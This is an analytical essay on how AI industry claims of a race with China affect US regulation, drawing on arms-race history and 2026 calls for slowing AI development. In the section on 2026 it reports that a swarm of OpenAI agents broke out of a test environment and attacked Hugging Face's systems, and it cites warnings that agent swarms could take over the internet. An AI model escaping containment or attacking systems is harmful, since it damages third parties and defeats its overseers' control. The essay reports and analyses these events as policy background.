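In April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats this as an early case of a company citing competition with China to fend off regulation, and follows the argument to the present. The article draws on research that its writer did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't independently confirm his view.

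Sam Altman had made a similar argument in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. A prediction can't fulfill itself unless its audience believes it, and this official evidently didn't believe Altman's.

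The race argument became more common once legislators started writing rules for powerful models. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test such models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook ads about the race with China. When Congress considered that year whether to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, a technology lobbyist said a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", according to Lawfare. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration in March 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests ranging from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules.

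People who agree that there is a race have drawn opposite conclusions from it. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Anthropic has supported such restrictions. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought it was better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. People use the same premise to argue both for selling chips and for withholding them, so many of them probably reached their conclusions for other reasons.

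Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, race claims can have an effect without changing lawmakers' minds. A senator who already dislikes a safety bill may find it easier to oppose it by citing national security than by citing Meta's profits.

In Transformer's best example of insiders influencing policy, the result was more government control. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that America was unprepared for competition with China. It recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022, with help from officials who had worked at the commission and related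 research groups. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The export controls restrict what companies may sell to China but not how they build or test their own models.

### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, describes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) how talk of an AI race leads to weaker oversight. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race "Regulation Sacrifice". In his account, companies and officials first describe AI as an arms race, and their listeners then see any rule as a strategic disadvantage. Governments drop rules at home and reduce international agreements to nonbinding declarations. Each country's deregulation gives the others a reason to deregulate, which leaves all of them less safe.

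Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

Altman's testimony offers some support for the second step. In May 2023 he suggested to a Senate committee that an agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. But by then OpenAI was a much larger business with more to lose from a license requirement, so he may have changed his position for commercial reasons and cited the race to defend it.

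The record on the third step is mixed. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day China's DeepSeek released R1. Sacks later said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke it, because the order had hampered American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. But R1 can't have been the reason, since Trump had promised during his 2024 campaign to revoke the order.

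In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters said that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws, again arguing that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Race claims therefore accompanied several decisions to weaken oversight, but they also failed to persuade legislators who had heard them many times.

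The last step has the least evidence. China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it was adding rules while the United States was removing them. Europe fits Abiri's account better. In November 2025 the European Commission, worried about competitiveness, proposed postponing some of the main requirements of its AI Act.

Abiri mostly sets aside whether the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He thinks that to help, deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead, speed up innovation and make the country more secure, and he argues it does none of these. On the first point, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He concludes that it makes no sense to sacrifice lasting safety for a lead that disappears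 within months. But someone who wants to keep racing could use the same figure to argue that even a short pause would lose the lead.

### Bessent's argument

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, around the time he said that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't, he warned that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying that there would be "no day after tomorrow".

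His argument deserves a serious answer, and people can find it persuasive without being greedy or dishonest. If the leading country in AI will gain a lasting advantage in everything else, and China will keep developing AI regardless of what America does, then an American pause gives up that advantage. The pause may not make Americans much safer either, because a catastrophe caused by a Chinese system would hurt them too.

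A self-fulfilling prophecy could affect only the second premise. Transformer's reporting suggests that the Chinese government isn't trying to reach superintelligence first. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. Chinese companies also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu, which says it wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

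None of this shows that China would stop if America did. Chinese companies could keep improving their models for ordinary commercial reasons. So Bessent could be right that China won't pause even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that it isn't racing for superintelligence. America would have to offer an agreement to find out whether China would pause under one.

Bessent's argument is also much stronger against a long American halt than against outside oversight in general. A law that gave evaluators a few weeks with each new model would only slightly shorten a lead measured in months. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Bessent's own government imposed a delay of about that length in June 2026. It used export controls to take two of Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity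 safeguards. Competition with China didn't prevent the government from acting when it considered the danger serious enough.

In September, Trump gave more than one reason for refusing to slow AI down. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. But he also called the companies' fears "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. Someone who believes the fears are a hoax has no reason to slow down, even if China offers to do the same. If the second reason was decisive, nothing insiders said about competition would have changed his answer.

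### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials have responded to at least one American insider's statement. In an essay on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development. He also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. When a reporter asked about the essay two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, also report that the state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay in an editorial.

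It isn't clear which half of the essay Guo objected to. Castillo and Chan present his answer as a response to Amodei's wish to hold China back. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents it as a response to American executives' calls to slow AI down, and doesn't mention the chips. If the restrictions were the problem, a proposal without them might have received a warmer answer. If China objects to slowing down at all, Bessent's pessimism looks more justified. Either way, asking a country to cooperate and to accept a permanent disadvantage in the same essay is a poor way to start a negotiation.

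Chinese leaders usually present themselves as the ones who want cooperation. In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI shouldn't become an "arena of confrontation" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). In July President Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai by calling for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026). These statements don't commit China to anything either, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to share. But the head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI risks. That is harder to dismiss as diplomacy, because his ministry is responsible for China's own security.

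There is one report of American race talk weakening the case for safety inside China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that America is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A self-fulfilling prophecy would have this effect in China, but the evidence is one unnamed person's remark about a government plan, not about an interview with an insider.

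Chinese companies may pay more attention to American policy than to what Americans say. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. A company in that position can infer from the embargo that America wants to stay ahead, without reading Amodei's essays.

Bessent was pessimistic about a pause but still pursued some cooperation with China. About a week after saying that America couldn't pause, he told Axios that the country was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. On September 20 he proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. According to Stanciuc (2026),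 in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept, and the Americans had kept export controls out of the talks.

In October Bessent was still criticizing AI "alarmism", though International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he also favored more cooperation with China. By November the US and China had set up a dialogue on superintelligence. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes plans to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to communicate about serious incidents, but no commitment to slow down. If China's testing turns out to be careful, American officials will have some evidence of how China behaves and will rely less on what people in Washington say about it.

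### What happens when voters hear about a race

Lawmakers also answer to voters, so race talk could weaken oversight by making it unpopular. Few experiments have tested this. The most relevant is from June 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants read nothing more, while others also read that America needed to stay ahead, that the race could cause catastrophic accidents, or that people everywhere share an interest in safe AI.

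Participants then rated how much they agreed with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Those who had read about catastrophic accidents agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment. Across all participants, the correlation between the two answers was about −0.05, so people who wanted to invest were hardly any less likely to want cooperation. Politicians who treat competition and cooperation as opposites may be misjudging their voters. But because every participant read about an arms race, the experiment can't show how the idea of a race affects people who would otherwise not have heard of it.

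Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. The other two differences mattered about a quarter as much.

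Participants in every country favored safety, although in China the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants preferred national rules. This fits the idea that living in one of the two supposed competitors makes people warier of shared rules. But the two countries differ from the others in many other ways, and Lundgren and Tallberg didn't vary what participants were told about an AI race.

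In the survey, people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs favored safety less strongly than others did. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to this group and hear from lobbyists far more often than voters do, so an experiment on congressional staff would be more useful than another survey of the public.

### Asking Congress for rules

In his September essay, Amodei used competition to argue for oversight. Garekar reports that Amodei wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and said voluntary action by one company wouldn't be enough. Sacks replied on social media that companies frightened by their own models could slow down whenever they liked, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected Amodei of regulatory capture, using rules to protect established companies from newer rivals.

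Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model suggests that Sacks has a point about short pauses. For longer pauses, his reply ignores the problem Amodei described. A law is one of the few ways to assure a company that its competitors will hold back too.

By December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most capable models, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which *Politico* published on October 16. The details of that bill come from *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026).

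| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Other provisions | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | If it is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Advanced models need approval before release | Evaluations | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | If it is dangerous | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Stay in force |
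| Anthropic's bill | If it shows a court that catastrophe is imminent | Evaluators need no license | Some lose their force |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what insiders say they need. Its limit on how fast capabilities may grow would apply to every developer under American law, so a company that accepted it would know that its American competitors had to hold back too. But most of the act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and in September Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, would do less to slow the race, because companies could still improve their internal models at full speed while they waited for approval.

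Anthropic's bill would do the least to limit the competition Anthropic complains about. If the government can stop a model only by proving that catastrophe is imminent, each company can keep racing until then, and each knows the others can too. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

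The gap has more charitable explanations than hypocrisy. A strong bill would need the signature of a president who calls the danger a hoax, and Anthropic may have preferred a weak law to none. Still, the bill is the most concrete evidence so far of how much Anthropic would accept to end the race.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has criticized AI companies for requesting regulation in public while the industry fights the rules that legislators write. He sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2025, while he was running for Congress, the political group Leading the Future chose him as its first target, saying that state laws like his would help China win. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz had launched the group that August, and it raised over $100 million.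 Bores said it wanted to make an example of him. If he is right, the money was meant to influence every other legislator who might consider a similar bill, and it was a costlier and more believable signal than any interview.

Bores's criticism doesn't fit all companies equally well. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, although a legislator may not see much difference, since he is the company's president. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and a campaign group connected to it spent money supporting Bores. Money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president therefore went to opposite sides of the same campaign, though both companies say they want oversight. In the November midterms, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those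 favoring safety did well, though AI seems to have decided few races.

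## Earlier arms races built on mistaken expectations

Like Americans who warn about China today, people in the past feared losing a race to a dangerous rival, and some of those rivals turned out not to be racing. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told AI researchers about two such mistakes, the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. He worried that well-meaning people would one day back a crash program to build AGI because they wrongly believed an opponent had one.

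Two more cases test the idea. In the 1970s, Soviet officials expanded a biological weapons program while telling their scientists that the Americans had one too. In the 1960s, American leaders predicted a rapid spread of nuclear weapons that never came. In each case we need to know what experts said about the rival, what was true, what people did because of the belief, and how the rival responded. A mistaken belief can start a race without coming true, since the rival may never join in.

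### Spirals and deterrence

The political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways of thinking about a hostile rival in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In one, the spiral model, both countries mainly want to be safe. One country builds weapons because it is afraid. The other doesn't recognize that fear, suspects an attack and builds weapons too. The first country takes this as proof that it was right, although its own weapons helped provoke the response.

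In the deterrence model, the rival really wants to expand, and it attacks when it thinks others are weak or unwilling to fight. Restraint then invites aggression, so expecting the worst is prudent. People who favor the spiral model tend to cite the outbreak of war in 1914, while those who favor the deterrence model tend to cite the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s.

Jervis thought each model fit some conflicts, and that people who argue over which one applies usually disagree about what the rival wants. Building weapons can restrain an expansionist country but frightens one that only wants to be safe. Either kind may respond by building more weapons of its own, so the response doesn't reveal which kind it is.

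### The German bomb

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission a few months earlier. HistoryNet notes that when the Allies later attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

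But in 1942 Germany decided against a crash program to build an atomic bomb. According to Belfield, its armaments minister and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country was short of workers and raw materials. German research continued on a small scale, while the United States spent as much as 0.4 percent of its GDP in a single year on the Manhattan Project.

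Belfield argues that the scientists who called for the project brought nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade. Historians usually give Einstein's letter a smaller role. It led at first to a committee with $6,000 to spend, and Roosevelt approved a serious effort only in October 1941, after a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. But fear of Germany also motivated the British work. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the refugee physicists whose calculations had started it, warned in 1940 that Germany might already be building a bomb and that the best protection was the threat to retaliate with another.

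Fear of a German bomb doesn't explain why the Manhattan Project continued after November 1944. By then Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission that followed the armies into Europe, had concluded that there was no German bomb. Joseph Rotblat then left the project, the only scientist to do so. Belfield quotes an account in which officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why.

By this time the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, and Rotblat later recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying at a dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Officials also had to account for the money. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if a project costing nearly $2 billion failed.

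The Germans never responded to the Manhattan Project because they didn't know about it. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the leading German scientists believed they were ahead and expected the Allies to want their reactor research after the war. As late as early 1945, someone in Germany sent a supposed agent in America questions so basic that the writer evidently didn't know about the huge reactors already running in Washington state.

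Fear of an arms race with Germany that never happened helped to start one with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody in America was publishing on fission anymore, and inferred that the Americans had a secret program. Soviet spies supplied many of the details, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A commenter on Belfield's essay argued that the scientists had to weigh the possibility that a murderous regime would get the bomb first, and Belfield agrees that their original decision was arguably right at the time. If facing a nuclear-armed Hitler without a bomb would have been twenty times as bad as building one unnecessarily, a 5 percent chance of a German bomb was enough to justify the project, but by late 1944 that chance was close to zero.

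### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November a panel chaired by Rowan Gaither told President Dwight Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. The panel wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Air Force and CIA analysts soon predicted that the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961.

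Daniel Ellsberg, whose memoir is Belfield's main source, was then a young analyst at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force. He and a colleague didn't join its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. They were sincere, and they were wrong. In September 1961, with satellite photographs to study, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg remembered the true number as four, compared with about forty American missiles. (Belfield dates the discovery to June, but the June estimate still credited the Soviets with 50 to 100 launchers.)

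The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". But his first ICBM was too expensive and cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so he bluffed while he waited for a better one.

Belfield thinks fear of the missile gap plausibly brought the American ICBM build-up forward by around five years. That estimate may be too high, since Eisenhower had made developing an ICBM a top national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. He also rejected most of the Gaither panel's advice, partly because American spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet force. The fear probably affected the eventual size of the American force more than the timing of the build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and more than 600 missiles on submarines.

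However, the government approved much of this force after learning that the gap didn't exist. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960, and Belfield says it remains unclear whether he believed in it. The Air Force, which would operate the new ICBMs, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength and asked for several thousand Minutemen. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave lower estimates, which officials mostly ignored. In a 1980 book on the decision, the strategic scholar Desmond Ball attributed the final number largely to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon and Congress.

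Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, put more weight on uncertainty. He said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. It had prepared for what the Soviets could build, and each side had reacted to the other's precautions, much as in Jervis's spiral.

The Soviet response also partly fits a spiral. In October 1961 a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly revealed how far ahead the United States was. The next year Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the ICBMs he lacked. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built ICBMs quickly, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States, ten years later than the 1960 date experts had predicted. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a self-fulfilling prophecy, although Soviet leaders might have built the missiles anyway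 once they had a design worth deploying.

### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stockpiles and let American and foreign reporters watch. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a convention that banned such weapons. But *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own program at the end of 1971.

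Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard*, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that former weapons scientists all remembered compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but others may well have believed them. The Americans had run a large program until 1969, so the KGB only had to persuade people that it had continued.

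From 1965 the Army and the FBI fed Moscow false information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the program was continuing in secret. Other officials found out in 1971 and stopped the operation. Milton Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the operation had no effect on the decision to violate the convention. But in their 2012 history of the Soviet program, he and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that false beliefs about the Americans may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax work, as Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports. Both could be true if the beliefs affected the size of the program but not its existence. The Soviets had started it in 1928, when no other country had one.

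Zilinskas gives most of the credit to people who wanted money. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the field. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up, and probably made his case by warning that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. He supposedly said that the Party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had to defend it from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless. Soviet military intelligence also often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win funding.

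For these people, the belief in American cheating was useful whether or not it was true. Alibek came to suspect that the most senior officials had always known the truth. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that inspected American sites. Before the trip, his superior told a member of the delegation to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons. During the inspections, one colonel climbed a water tower to look for weapons, and a suspicious round building turned out to hold road salt. Afterward, the superior helped attach a summary to the delegation's report, claiming that the delegation had found the evidence. Inspections do little to correct a false belief when the people who report the results depend on that belief.

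A reviewer of Alibek's book in The New York Review of Books offers a darker explanation, that Soviet leaders saw the convention as a chance to gain a monopoly. If so, they expanded their program because they thought the Americans had stopped. This explanation fits the deterrence model, in which restraint encourages an aggressive rival, while the KGB's story fits the spiral model. The two explanations call for opposite policies, and historians can't determine which is right while the Russian archives stay closed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that even Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not definitively establish the program's purpose.

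The KGB's accusation was false, and the United States didn't restart its offensive program even after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described what his country had been doing. For most of the two decades before he defected, the Americans knew too little to react. They might have learned sooner if the convention had included inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union had removed that provision from the British draft.

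### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. China became the fifth in October 1964. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, only five more countries built nuclear weapons over the next forty years (India, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and South Africa later gave up its weapons.

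Kennedy may simply have been wrong. Nuclear weapons are expensive, and many countries that could have built them relied on American protection instead. The Center also points out that no chain of proliferation followed when Israel, surrounded by rivals, developed a bomb in the late 1960s.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks instead that the danger was real and that American officials averted it because they saw it coming. Quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), he says that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving toward a bomb after China's test, and that American efforts were important in stopping all but India. In January 1965, a committee led by Gilpatric, the official who had exposed the missile gap as false, urged President Lyndon Johnson to do much more to stop the spread. The Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Miller's *Nuclear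 Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (2015) attributes the later decline in proliferation mostly to the threat of American sanctions, which became credible in the 1970s.

If Miller is right, the forecast was partly a self-defeating prophecy. But Kennedy's speech may have mattered less than the Chinese test, and the existing nuclear powers would have wanted to keep others out whatever anyone predicted. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons also promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, so each had better reason to expect its neighbors to hold back.

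A forecast of this kind can also help bring about what it predicts. The Center warned that calling the spread of nuclear weapons unavoidable if Iran got a bomb "could become a self-fulfilling prophecy", because it would give other Middle Eastern countries an excuse. But Kennedy led a government that had the means to prevent the spread, and he predicted it only if prevention failed, a condition that race fatalists leave out.

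### Four chosen cases

We can't learn from these cases how often beliefs about a rival fulfill themselves. Suppose governments have issued a hundred warnings that a rival was racing. Someone looking for famous mistakes could find the same few examples whether eighty of the warnings were accurate or only twenty. When a reader raised this problem, Belfield agreed that his essay didn't show which mistake was more common. He had meant it as a cautionary tale and based it mainly on two books.

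Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets did it in four years. Someone who remembers only the missile gap, when officials overestimated the Soviets, is likely to be too slow to believe an accurate warning.

Looking for mistaken races also leaves out the most successful self-fulfilling prophecies, because those look correct in hindsight. Belfield suggests that countries may have judged their rivals correctly in the race to build dreadnought battleships in the early 1900s. But if Britain and Germany each built ships because it expected the other to, those expectations would have helped make the estimates accurate. To measure how often this happens, a historian would have to list every serious warning from a given period, including the forgotten ones, and estimate for each what the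 rival would have done if nobody had acted on it.

### Secret programs and public statements

AI companies know far more about each other than these governments did, partly because they sell their models to anyone who pays. They would struggle to stay as wrong as the missile gap estimates were about a rival's model that customers already use, but could more easily do so about one that the rival keeps internal. Rivals' intentions are harder to observe than their products, and fatalist insiders mostly make claims about intentions.

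Secrecy also limited how far the false beliefs could spread. Germany couldn't match a project it didn't know about. By contrast, when an AI company tells investors that it can't risk slowing down, its competitors hear it the same day and can respond.

Of these cases, Khrushchev's boast most resembles a fatalist interview. He said publicly that he was racing when he wasn't, and Americans who already feared him believed it. When Nixon truthfully said that he had stopped, Soviet officials either didn't believe him or pretended not to. If frightened people are quicker to believe that a rival is racing than that it has stopped, a fatalist remark will do more harm than a reassuring one can undo. Two examples are too few to establish this, and Sputnik made Khrushchev's boast plausible.

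Belfield wanted scientists to learn that they had some control over whether a race began. American physicists had called for the bomb and then built it, which neither the government nor the army could have done without them. He warned AI researchers against thinking that they can't prevent a race and may as well join it to shape it.

Congress could force American AI companies to open their laboratories, a power nobody had over Moscow. A company that falls behind risks losing customers and investors, not a war, so it seems to have less reason to assume the worst, unless its executives believe, as some do, that a careless rival could kill everyone. Executives who believe that are in a position closer to Szilárd's than to an ordinary businessman's.

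## The calls for a slower pace in 2026 and what followed

In 2022 Belfield urged AI researchers not to assume that they were powerless to prevent a race. In March 2023, many of them signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and no leading company announced a pause. Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right* that Elon Musk signed the letter and then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. That month, seven companies promised the White House that they would let outside experts test their models before release, but didn't promise to slow down.

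In the second half of 2026, some of the executives who had not signed in 2023 called for a slower pace. What followed is the best available evidence on whether insiders can change the race by talking about it. The evidence is weak, because there is no second AI industry to compare with and several things happened to this one within a few months.

### From the July statement to Amodei's essay

The first call came in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for tools to slow the whole field. Some signatories were senior enough to influence their employers' plans, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic signed too, five months after defending the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, since he had objected only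 to Anthropic stopping alone. By September 19, the number of signatories had grown to 1,386. Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and left in 2024, commented that pacing would work "only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse.

During the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the company's website, "An Alien Mind," which Dario Amodei later cited as evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. On September 8, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made the subject national news.

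Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same flaws could do catastrophic damage. He wanted every company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

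Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed current models could teach researchers so much that "even an extra year or two" might greatly reduce the risk.

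He proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments didn't have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because companies that coordinate can run into legal trouble.
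3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step, letting evaluators in, was the only one Anthropic could take alone, and it doesn't slow anything down by itself. Amodei argued for starting there on the grounds that people can't trust a promise to slow down until someone can check it.

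### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis said

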